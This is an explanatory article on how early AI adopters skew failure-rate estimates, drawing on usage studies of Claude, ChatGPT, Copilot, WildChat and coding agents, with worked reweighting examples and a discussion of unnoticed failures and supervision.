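# Early adopters of AI and the failure rates they produce

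## Why early users may misrepresent later failures

An early adopter is a person or organisation that uses a technology before most of its eventual users do. The American sociologist Everett Rogers gave the term its standard meaning in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), where he called the first 2.5% of people to take up a new practice "innovators" and the next 13.5% "early adopters". He wrote that early adopters tended to have more schooling and higher standing than those who followed, and that their neighbours looked to them before deciding for themselves. The distinction between the two groups matters little for the study of failures, since both adopt well before the majority.

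Early users' experience carries great weight because, for a while, there is no other evidence. Developers read the logs of a limited release before widening it, and regulators assess a new product using incident reports from the people who already own it. Forecasters project today's reliability onto a much larger economy. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, for instance, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) used the success rate of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, during one week of November 2025 to lower an estimate of annual labour productivity growth over the next decade from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points. That success rate came from people who had chosen to use Claude and had chosen what to ask it, unlike most of the workers whose productivity the estimate concerns.

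Statisticians call the resulting gap a selection effect. The observed users' results differ from those of the target users because the observed users are not a random sample of them.

### The failure rate as a weighted average

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the number of uses, miles, patients or sessions in which a failure could have happened. The rate means little unless readers know the kind of failure and the unit of exposure. For example, wrong answers per message and wrong answers per conversation are different rates for the same chatbot.

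Any overall rate is an average across groups of users, weighted by how much each group uses the system:

> true failure rate = sum over groups of (share of use × failure rate in the group)

The shares add up to one and make up the user mix, that is, how use divides among kinds of user, task and setting. Two extensions bring the formula closer to practice. Developers see only the failures that somebody notices, so the rate in their records is

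> observed failure rate = sum over groups of (share of use × failure rate × chance that someone notices a failure)

and anyone deciding whether a product is safe enough needs a third quantity:

> expected harm per use = sum over groups of (share of use × failure rate × average harm per failure)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts encounter a failure in 2% of uses and novices in 10%. At first, experts account for 95% of use, so the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10%, or 2.4%. Later the product spreads and novices account for 60% of use, which raises the rate to 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 10%, or 6.8%. The failure rate has nearly tripled, although the software has not changed and no user has become worse at using it.

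Whether the developer sees this depends on who notices what. Let experts notice 90% of their failures, and let novices notice either 20% or 10% of theirs:

| | 95% experts, 5% novices | 40% experts, 60% novices |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2.40% | 6.80% |
| Observed rate if novices notice 20% | 1.81% | 1.92% |
| Observed rate if novices notice 10% | 1.76% | 1.32% |
| Unnoticed failures if novices notice 10% | 0.64% | 5.48% |

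If novices notice a fifth of their failures, almost none of the rise appears in the records. If they notice a tenth, the recorded failure rate falls even though unnoticed failures increase more than eightfold. Novices fail five times as often as experts, so the recorded rate falls whenever they are less than a fifth as likely as experts to notice a failure, which here means noticing less than 18% of their failures.

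Harm may not rise in proportion to failures. Suppose an expert's failure causes one unit of harm and a novice's causes five, because the novice acts on the error. Expected harm then rises from 44 to 308 units per thousand uses, a sevenfold increase, while failures rise less than threefold. If novices instead use the system for trivial things and each of their failures causes a fifth of a unit, expected harm stays at 20 units per thousand uses under both mixes of users. Total harm would still grow with the number of uses.

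The example assumes that novices who come late fail as often as novices who came early, which is often untrue in real data. The first 5% were curious enough to try an unfamiliar product unprompted, while the later 60% will include people whose employer installed it. If these newcomers fail 15% of the time, the overall rate reaches 9.8%, and nobody would have seen this coming from the early data. Reweighting, which recomputes the average with the target population's user mix, relies on the same assumption. It also can't account for later kinds of use that never occurred among the early ones, a problem known as lack of overlap.

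### Where the distortion comes from

Early and late use of an AI system can differ in who uses it, what they use it for, how it is supervised, and how often anyone notices a failure. The users and their tasks together define the groups and each group's share of use. Supervision, meaning a check by a person who can catch or reverse an error before it does harm, mainly affects how much harm each failure does. The observed failure rate differs from the true rate when failures go unnoticed.

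Users shape the output they get. Appel and colleagues estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's prompt and each of Claude's replies. Across 117 countries, the two measures had a correlation of 0.925. The model can produce sophisticated answers but tends to do so only for sophisticated prompts. Claude made both estimates, however, so some of the correlation may come from how it rates text. Long-standing Claude users also have more successful conversations than newcomers, though this could have more than one cause.

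Success rates vary at least as much between tasks as between people. In the same data, 61% of conversations about developing and debugging software succeeded, against 78% of those about managing personal life, again with Claude as the judge. Claude's users also choose their own tasks, so their success rate is not equivalent to a score on a fixed set of tasks, such as those assigned by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. Appel and colleagues point out that if people avoid tasks they expect to fail, the observed success rate overstates what the model would achieve on the full range. Knowing what to avoid is presumably a skill, and latecomers have had less time to learn it.

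The same report allows a natural comparison of use with and without close supervision. People who use Claude through its chat product can read each reply and correct course, while developers who build Claude into their own software through its programming interface mostly automate the work. The success rate was 67% in chat and 49% through the interface. Through the interface, it fell to 50% at tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chat, it fell that far only at about 19 hours, a figure obtained by extrapolation. The two samples are far from directly comparable, because the interface sample held single exchanges rather than whole conversations and covered a different mix of tasks. Still, the gap fits the idea that human supervision rescues a good deal of work that the model alone would have gotten wrong. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper,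 reports that 66% of US firms that use AI use it solely to augment tasks. If such a firm later removes the human supervision, more of the model's errors may get through even if its error rate stays the same.

Measured failure rates also depend on what users notice. A failure is visible if the user notices and reacts to it, so that it shows up in logs or complaints, and invisible if the user accepts it as a success. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimated satisfaction with OpenAI's chatbot by using a classifier to look for signs of pleasure or annoyance in the user's next message, if there was one. This method would miss the failure when someone copies down a wrong dose and closes the window, because there is no next message to classify.

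All four distortions concern differences between one population of uses and another. A failure rate can also change for reasons unrelated to selection. The developer may release a better or worse model, which changes the rate within each group but not each group's share of use. Or the same user may improve with practice (learning by doing). This is easy to confuse with selection because a user who has stayed for a year has had more practice than a newcomer and very likely differs in many other ways. The comparison also omits people who gave up in the meantime (survivorship bias).

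Published trends tend to combine these causes. In the ChatGPT data, good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. OpenAI released new models in that period, which may well explain the improvement, but the mix of requests also changed. Technical help, where good interactions outnumbered bad ones by only 2.7 to 1, fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. Requests for information or advice, which scored better than requests to produce something, became a larger share of the total. Both shifts would raise the ratio even if the models stayed the same. Multimedia requests, the worst-scoring topic at 1.7 to 1, grew from 2% to just over 7%, which would lower it. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better models without holding the mix of requests constant.

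Early users can bias estimates of later failures in either direction. Careful experts make a system look safer than it will be for careless users, while people who bring it their hardest problems make it look worse than it will be for those who want a recipe. Based on the success rates that Appel and colleagues report, the average rate of unsuccessful conversations would fall by 1.7 points for every ten percentage points of use that moved from software development to personal chores. Their comparison of countries may reflect the same effect, since success was lower where prompts reflected more education, possibly because educated users attempt harder tasks. Among US states, the association was in the opposite direction, and it stopped being statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other features of use.

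### How the mix of AI users has changed

The best-documented case is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022 and about 10% of the world's adults were using by July 2025. Among active users whose first names the researchers could classify, around 80% had typically masculine names in the first few months, compared with 48% by June 2025. Use outside work rose from 53% of messages in June 2024 to 73% a year later, and new users explain little of that rise. Chatterji and colleagues found that the earliest cohort in their comparison shifted away from work use at almost the same rate as the whole user base. Because existing users' tasks changed, an analyst who adjusted only for sign-up date would miss most of the shift.

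OpenAI has since extended the series with three updates. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people with typically feminine names made up over half of classifiable users in the first quarter, and that people over 35 were sending a growing share of messages. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, and that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first weeks. *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that by August the share of messages from people over 35 had risen over the year in nearly every country, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. All three updates leave out business accounts, and the age figures cover only people who stated their age. The updates document the shares in the formula but give no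 failure rate for any group.

Claude's early users were more technical than ChatGPT's, and its current users still are. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in their data, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier study, and they attribute the gap partly to different users. The failure rate among one assistant's early adopters may therefore be a poor guide to the rate among another's, and a worse guide to the rate among the public.

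Appel and colleagues also compared countries at different stages of adoption. Coursework was most prominent in the poorest countries, where few people use Claude, and personal use was most prominent in the richest, where many do. They interpret this as a simple adoption curve in which students and technical users with specific, valuable applications come first, and casual users with more varied purposes follow. They also suggest that coursework may suit the free version better than complex professional work does, so ability to pay could produce the same pattern, and that people in rich countries have more free time and steadier internet access for inessential uses. The data cover many countries in a single week, and a poor country may not follow the same path as a rich one.

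Changes in Claude's user base over time point the same way, though less clearly. Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of chat conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The average US hourly wage for the tasks people brought fell from $49.30 to $47.90. New sign-ups brought in more casual users, but winter holidays explain some of the fall in coursework, and programmers were moving from the chat product to the programming interface. Part of the apparent broadening of the user base therefore comes from early adopters dropping out of the chat data.

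AI use has spread less widely among American firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of firms were using AI in early May 2026, including 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 37%. Use had grown since December among firms with 20 or more employees but had not changed significantly among smaller ones, so the gap by size was widening. TechInformed, citing a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported a later figure of just over 21% for the second quarter. The same paper found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

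These figures need care when used as weights. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculated that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing between the old series and the new. Much of the apparent growth in manufacturers' use across that date therefore came from the change in the questionnaire. The unit counted matters just as much. At the end of 2025 about 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked for a firm that had adopted AI in some form. A failure rate per use needs the number of uses as its denominator, and none of these figures provides it.

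In Allen's comparison, health care and social assistance lagged behind finance and professional services in adopting AI, although the official classification counts pharmaceutical companies as manufacturing and so leaves out some medical use. Appel and colleagues likewise found little use of Claude for transport workers' tasks. A failure in either field can injure someone, but so far relatively few of the uses available for estimating a general failure rate come from these fields.

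## Chat assistants: experienced and new users compared

Long-standing users of Claude have more successful conversations than newcomers do. If practice explains the difference, today's newcomers will improve, and their failure rate will be lower in a year. If the early users were better suited to the product from the start, the newcomers' failure rate will stay about the same, and the overall rate will rise as more people like the newcomers join. Logs from chat assistants give some evidence about which explanation is right, and a rough idea of how many failures users never mention.

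### The gap between experienced and new users

Anthropic's March 2026 report compares the two groups using a week of Claude conversations from that February. It counts users as experienced if they had signed up at least six months earlier and puts everyone else in the other group. Experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

Experienced users do better partly because they ask for different things. When the researchers compared users within narrow categories of request, such as the financial analysis of particular companies, the gap shrank from 5 points to about 3, so the choice of tasks accounted for roughly 2 points. It is a little surprising that this choice helps experienced users, because they make fewer personal requests, and Claude did better at personal chores than at software development in Anthropic's earlier data. Presumably they choose,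 among their work tasks, the ones that Claude handles well.

The final comparison also held constant which Claude model people used, their language and country, and whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal purposes. The gap rose slightly, to about 4 points, so these factors on balance worked against experienced users. One possible reason for the remaining gap between people making similar requests in similar circumstances is that experienced users more often refined a piece of work over several rounds and less often delegated it entirely. The request categories don't measure difficulty, so if experienced users bring harder versions of the same request, 4 points understates their advantage.

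The uncontrolled gap of 5 points is the right starting point for forecasting the overall failure rate, because newcomers will bring their own tasks rather than those of experienced users. If newcomers' share of conversations rose from 20% to 80%, the failure rate would rise by 3 points. This would be a modest change, since about a third of Claude conversations were unsuccessful in November 2025.

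All of these figures rest on Claude's judgement of whether a conversation succeeded. In Anthropic's January report, researchers compared Claude's verdicts with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts from users who had sent feedback, and they claim only that the measure points in the right direction. If Claude misjudges both groups equally often, the true gap is larger than the measured one. Unequal errors are more worrying because they could create a gap where none exists. For example, if both groups fail in a third of their conversations, but Claude counts 20% of newcomers' failures and 32% of experienced users' failures as successes because the experienced users' transcripts look more competent, the measured failure rates would differ by 4 points. Nobody has shown that Claude does this, but the comparison can't rule it out because the sample was small and included only people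 who chose to send feedback.

### Selection or practice

Survivorship bias remains because controls cannot add the people who gave up back into the data. In an invented example, half of new users succeed in 75% of their conversations and the other half in 55%, for an average of 65%. If half of the less successful group give up within six months and everyone else stays, the average rises by 3.3 points to 68.3%, even though nobody has improved.

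The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the result as evidence that using AI well is a skill that improves with practice. Anthropic's researchers are more careful. They favour learning by doing as the explanation, but mention that early adopters may be more technical and that people who stay may have tasks that suit Claude. They argue that their controls rule out simple versions of these alternatives, which is fair for the mix of tasks. But whatever the controls, someone who has written clear instructions since their first day will look the same after a year as someone who learned to write them.

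Separating the two explanations requires following the same people over time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) did this for Bing Copilot, the chat assistant in Microsoft's search engine. They had logs from January to September 2024 and dropped everyone who appeared in the first three months, assuming that most people who first appeared later were new. To include enough heavy users, they sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from one day to 50 or more. This gave them 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations between April and September. They then compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter.

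Individual Copilot users barely changed over time. The length of their sentences, a rough indicator of how complex their messages were, grew by 6–10%, and the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task rose by 2% at most. Changes in the whole user population over the same months were about three times as large, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Heavy users already behaved differently in their earliest conversations, so practice can't have produced most of the difference. The number of distinct kinds of task people brought also fell by 10–30% between the first part of their history and the last.

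Copilot use changed because different people were joining. Simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2% over the six months, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. When Hicke and Tomlinson grouped occasional users by the date of their first conversation, later arrivals differed from earlier ones in the same ways that overall use had changed. On ChatGPT, however, Chatterji and colleagues found that the earliest users shifted away from work-related use at almost the same rate as everyone else. Some habits may therefore be more stable than others, or habits may be more stable on some products than on others.

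*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) also found, in 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users, that people settled early into stable ways of phrasing requests. How much they explored at the beginning was strongly correlated with whether they stayed. This suggests that the people who stay already differ from those who leave before practice has had time to have much effect, which makes survivorship bias a more plausible explanation of the gap among Claude users.

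This evidence counts against learning by doing as the main explanation but doesn't settle the matter, partly because the measure of completion is poor. Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled the same 300 conversations and agreed on only 62% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.25. GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model that labelled the full dataset, agreed with one of them on 52% of the conversations and with the other on 39%. The sample deliberately included many apparent failures, and the researchers estimate that agreement on an ordinary mix would be 72% and 81%. Many disagreements concerned conversations in which the user had typed something like "Hi" and there was nothing to complete. The researchers therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete a task was, so a user could learn to get much better answers without changing this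 measure.

Hicke and Tomlinson also observed users for no longer than six months, which is where Anthropic's experienced group begins. If people take a year to become good at using an assistant, the improvement would appear in Anthropic's comparison but not in the Copilot data. Looking up facts in a search engine may also take less learning than programming with Claude. Still, only the Copilot study observed the same people twice, and it found little improvement, so developers would be unwise to assume that newcomers' failure rates will fall to the level of long-standing users.

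Later Copilot users brought more complex tasks than earlier ones, while later Claude users brought more casual ones, probably because the products started with different kinds of users. Many of Copilot's first users treated it as a search engine, and about 5% of conversations at the start of the period only asked for a particular website. Claude attracted programmers first. Both user bases may have been moving towards a similar, more ordinary mix. Copilot's completion rate rose slightly as its users changed, whereas Claude's newcomers succeed less often than its established users. If the completion measure is reliable, an early failure rate would have somewhat overestimated Copilot's later failure rate and underestimated Claude's.

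### Complaints and unnoticed failures

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how many failures a count of complaints would miss. They used a Claude model to judge whether each of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, contained a failure. A failure counted as visible if the user corrected the assistant, complained or repeated the request. About 63% of the conversations contained a failure, and of these, 12% had only visible failures, 79% had only invisible ones, and 9% had both. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where users can often test what they receive.

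The 79% figure needs some care because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object in a later one. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share was 50%. The same category includes people who saw that the answer was useless and closed the window, and people who believed it. Complaint counts miss both groups, but only those who believed the answer are likely to act on the error.

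Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the original users' messages to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The improvement is informative, although another model judged it. The finding about visibility is much less informative, because no user saw the new answers, so none could have complained.

In a follow-up study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined whose failures go unnoticed. They took about 1,000 WildChat conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025. A Claude model used a four-level scale of "fluency" to rate how skilfully the user worked with the assistant, and the researchers used their earlier method to find failures. They excluded two large batches of near-identical prompts, which left 20,969 conversations.

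Failures appeared in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations and 24% of the least fluent users'. Yet 59% of the most fluent users' failing conversations had only visible failures, compared with 12% for the least fluent, while 22.1% and 85.6% respectively had only invisible ones. The remainder had both. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates gives the percentage of all conversations in each category:

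| | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 64% | 24% |
| Visible failures only | 38% | 3% |
| Invisible failures only | 14% | 21% |
| Both kinds | 12% | under 1% |

A developer who counted only complaints would overestimate how well the product works for beginners compared with experts. Complaints appear in half of the most fluent users' conversations and in 3 or 4% of the least fluent users', a ratio of about fourteen to one. The most fluent users do have more failures, but the ratio is less than three to one. Conversations that go wrong without any sign of trouble are more common among the least fluent users.

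The error gets worse as the user mix changes. Suppose these two groups each account for half of conversations at first, and the least fluent users later account for 90%. The share of conversations with a complaint falls from 27% to 8%, which overstates the drop in failures. The share with any failure falls only from 44% to 28%, and the share with only invisible failures rises from 17% to 20%.

Fluent users notice many more failures, but the most fluent still missed at least one in 26% of their conversations, compared with 21% for the least fluent. These figures include conversations in which the user caught other failures. The most fluent users also attempted more complex tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point scale of complexity, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent.

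Potts and Sudhof tried to separate skill from difficulty with a regression that controlled for task complexity, conversation length, subject and the number of skilful behaviours. Each step up the fluency scale raised the odds of success by about 12%, and each extra point of complexity cut them by about 40%. By these estimates, the most fluent users bring tasks hard enough to outweigh the benefit of their skill, which would help explain why they fail more often overall. The estimate for skill is fragile, though. Conversations often run long because something has gone wrong, so controlling for length removes part of the outcome the regression is supposed to explain.

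More fundamentally, the fluency ratings and the failure labels come from the same conversations. The model treated questioning and refining the assistant's output as signs of fluency, and passive acceptance was the strongest indicator of a low rating. But pushing back also makes a failure visible. Someone who asks a simple question, gets a correct answer and leaves has no chance to show skill, and may get a low rating even though the conversation went well. So some of the difference between the two groups comes from how the study defined them. The ratings also describe conversations rather than people, so the same person could be rated highly fluent in one conversation and minimally fluent in the next. They don't measure how long someone has used AI.

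The failure labels also have little human confirmation. In their first study, Potts and Sudhof reviewed transcripts by hand to develop the categories, but the agreement they report is between two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models agreed most, with a kappa of 0.84, when both worked from the same short list of signals that models had already extracted from the conversation. When each read the full conversation instead, kappa fell to 0.62. Working from the same list probably makes agreement easier, whether or not the list is accurate.

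Despite these doubts, developers still face the basic problem, and changes in how people use AI may make it worse. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that the median conversation producing a blog post or article involved 13 exchanges in its chat and office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, its tool for longer autonomous tasks. When a user sends one prompt and takes the result, the log contains little evidence of whether the result was good.

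### How unusual WildChat's users are

WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Users reached it through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A random member of the public would be unlikely to look for a chatbot there.

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with their Copilot data and found large differences even among people who used each service on ten days or fewer. Among these occasional users, programming accounted for 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing accounted for 21.6% and 3.5%. Travel was more common in Copilot, at 3.2% compared with 0.6% in WildChat. The researchers also compared the subjects people discussed using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. WildChat's divergence was 0.28 from Copilot's light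 users and 0.19 from its heavy users, so WildChat's users as a whole more closely resemble Copilot's heavy users, though imperfectly.

Some of WildChat's "users" may be software sending prompts in bulk. Hicke and Tomlinson found that conversations built on repeated templates made up 39% of the dataset, including a single template for a character in an online game that appeared more than 200,000 times. The most common templates mostly arrived in bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded conversations from that month onwards. Potts and Sudhof removed the two largest sets from their fluency study but kept sampling until July 2025, so 11 of their 27 months fall in the excluded period. Some of their least fluent "users" could therefore be software, which would not complain about the responses it received.

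WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address. One person with a phone and a laptop may count as two users, and a household may count as one. This makes the dataset weak evidence of how individuals' habits change over time, which Zhu and colleagues used it to study. Poor identification of users may also partly explain why occasional and regular users differed far less in WildChat than in Copilot.

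WildChat has the same weakness as any record of early adopters as a basis for estimating how often the wider public fails to notice errors. People who seek out a chatbot on a developers' website may well notice more errors than the average user, in which case invisible failures would make up an even larger share of the failures that the wider public meets. But the average user may also ask for simpler things and meet fewer failures. The dataset can't show which effect is larger for a given product. To find out, the developer would need to audit a random sample of that product's sessions.

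## Coding agents and users without expertise

A wrong answer from a chat assistant does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an AI agent can act on its own, using tools to run programs, edit files or send messages. The user of a coding agent describes a change to some software, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program, reads any error messages and tries again until the change works or the agent needs an answer from the user. Researchers call each of these actions a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has about four prompts, each setting off around ten actions. Users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

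### Why software came first

Programmers can easily catch and reverse an agent's mistakes. Automated tests, which many projects had long before agents existed, show within minutes whether a change has broken something. Version control stores every earlier state of the code, so a programmer can compare the new version with the old one line by line and restore the old one with a single command. Customers usually see nothing until somebody releases the new version. A bad edit may therefore take only a few minutes to fix, whereas a payment to a fraudster or a medical record sent to the wrong person is harder to take back.

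Software engineering was by far the most common early use of agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's API, and used Claude to classify them. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in 73%, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic treats the supervision figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also can't see any checks that customers make later.

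These averages are weak evidence about agents in medicine or finance. If one field made 4% of tool calls and no other field took irreversible actions, a fifth of that field's actions could be irreversible and the overall share would still be 0.8%. All of the field's agents could also work without a human in the loop, since 27% of tool calls apparently have none. The sample is of actions rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times as much as a medical agent that looks up one record. Anthropic also left out kinds of task that only a few customers had, so a new medical use would be missing at first. Some of the riskiest actions that remained may have been tests rather than real work.

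The share of sessions that include an irreversible action is almost certainly higher than the share of actions that are irreversible. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and such actions occurred independently, a session of forty actions would contain at least one about 27% of the time. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of session, which would lower that figure.

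Even a correct average for software would not apply to other fields, because the average depends on how easily people can check the work. Anthropic's researchers point out that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. In some fields, checking may require the same expertise as doing the work, which users without expertise lack.

### How supervision changes with experience

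By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent's work more often, on around 9% of prompts, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching for trouble.

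This is plausible, but the most experienced users in the data were very unusual. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. They may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who disliked the product had presumably quit long before their 750th session. Someone who can't read code may also turn on auto-approval because the requests are annoying. The setting would look the same in the logs, but that user would be much less able to step in when something went wrong.

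Supervision also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. In the sample from the programming interface, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks involved a human, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

Independent data show how much work early users put into supervising coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, so *SWE-chat* gives less reason than Anthropic's data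 to expect the agent to make up for an inattentive user.

The sessions succeed partly because developers correct the agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined it as they went. A user who can't tell what needs refining would probably get a worse result from the same agent.

Even experts have limited attention. In October, Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* described a study of Anthropic's staff, who must be among the earliest adopters. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

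### Novices and experts

The most direct evidence about users without expertise is Anthropic's June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. Because the rating is specific to the task, an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow counts as an expert at that task, while a senior engineer trying an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

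Anthropic used two main measures of success. A session was at least a partial success if Claude judged that the user had achieved some of what they set out to do. It was a verified success if Claude judged that it had fully succeeded and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. The researchers excluded the roughly 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal. They compared sessions of the same kind, subject, month and estimated value, and accounted for whether the user worked in software.

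| | Novices | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success in troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% |
| Troubled sessions abandoned | 19% | 5–7% |

A troubled session is one with clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. It counts as abandoned if it failed and produced no code.

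Novices do worse on every measure, but some of the 85% of their sessions without verified success may still have succeeded. A session doesn't count as a verified success if a novice gets a working program but neither tests it nor says thank you. Experts know what to test, so some of their advantage on this measure may come from producing better evidence rather than better software. The partial success measure is less affected by this problem but relies more on Claude's judgement.

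Expert users of Claude Code failed less often than novices doing comparable work, whereas WildChat's most fluent users failed more often than the least fluent. As with the fluency ratings for WildChat, Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user whom Claude kept correcting would get a low expertise rating in a session that was probably going badly anyway, which would exaggerate the gap between experts and novices. Novices who accepted broken software without complaint would shrink it, because their sessions would look more successful than they were.

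Such data can easily miss abandoned sessions. Anthropic's logs include them, but the logs that Baumann and colleagues used reach a public repository only if the developer keeps some of the agent's work. The average session in their data scored 73.2 out of 100 for success, again as judged by a model. They calculate that if missing, abandoned sessions made up 30% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 51.2. They also describe their users as early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

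Two of Anthropic's findings are evidence against a large rise in failures as coding agents spread. Users get most of the benefit of expertise by the intermediate level, so they need only a working grasp of the problem. Occupation also matters little. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26%. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%, and managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because managers are more likely to say when they have got what they wanted.

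The occupational comparison, however, leaves out the roughly 30% of sessions in which Claude could not infer an occupation. It also leaves out every abandoned session, because it includes only sessions that produced code and abandoned sessions by definition produced none. Lawyers or accountants who started using a coding agent by early 2026 were probably more comfortable with computers than most of their colleagues.

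### What happens if novices become half of users

The partial-success figures allow a simple forecast by reweighting. Here a complete failure is a session without even partial success, which describes 23% of novices' sessions and 8–9% of those at intermediate level or above. Suppose that novices now account for 10% of sessions and later account for 50%, and take 8.5% as the failure rate for everyone else:

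> at first: 0.10 × 23% + 0.90 × 8.5% = 9.95%
>
> later: 0.50 × 23% + 0.50 × 8.5% = 15.75%

Complete failures would rise from about 10% of sessions to about 16%, an increase of more than half. The relative increase would be much smaller if failure included every session without verified success. The same change in users would lower verified success from about 29% to 23%, so sessions without it would rise from 71% to 77%, or by less than a tenth.

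The calculation holds several things fixed:

- the failure rate within each group, so that novices who arrive later fail as often as those who came early;
- the model and the product built around it;
- the kinds of task people attempt and how difficult they are;
- how closely people supervise the agent, and how well Claude recognises failures;
- the harm that each failure does, if the result is to serve as a guide to total harm.

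The failure rate among novices is perhaps the most doubtful figure, because those who come later may be less persistent. If the additional novices failed 35% of the time, the overall rate would reach about 21%. If a better model halved the original failure rates in both groups, the overall rate would instead fall to about 8% despite the influx of novices, and a developer who looked only at the total would see an improvement.

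The mix of tasks changed during Anthropic's study. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19% in seven months, while the combined share of writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. A forecast that assumes a constant mix of tasks might be wrong within a year.

Dividing users by occupation gives a much less worrying forecast. Among sessions that produced code, 11% failed completely when the user had a software job and 12% when the user had another job. If the second group grew from 10% of these sessions to 50%, the failure rate would rise only from 11.1% to 11.5%. The two forecasts differ because people from outside software are not necessarily novices at what they are trying to do. An analyst therefore needs to know whether newcomers will bring problems from their own field or problems they don't understand, which job titles alone don't show.

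### Security flaws that tests miss

A program can do everything the user asked and still have a fault that is hard to check for, such as one that lets an attacker read its database. Baumann and colleagues looked for such faults by running Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns, before and after each saved change. They found 0.47 new security problems per thousand lines where the agent had written at least 99% of the code, a practice known as vibe coding, compared with 0.15 where human and agent had both contributed and 0.12 where the human had written everything.

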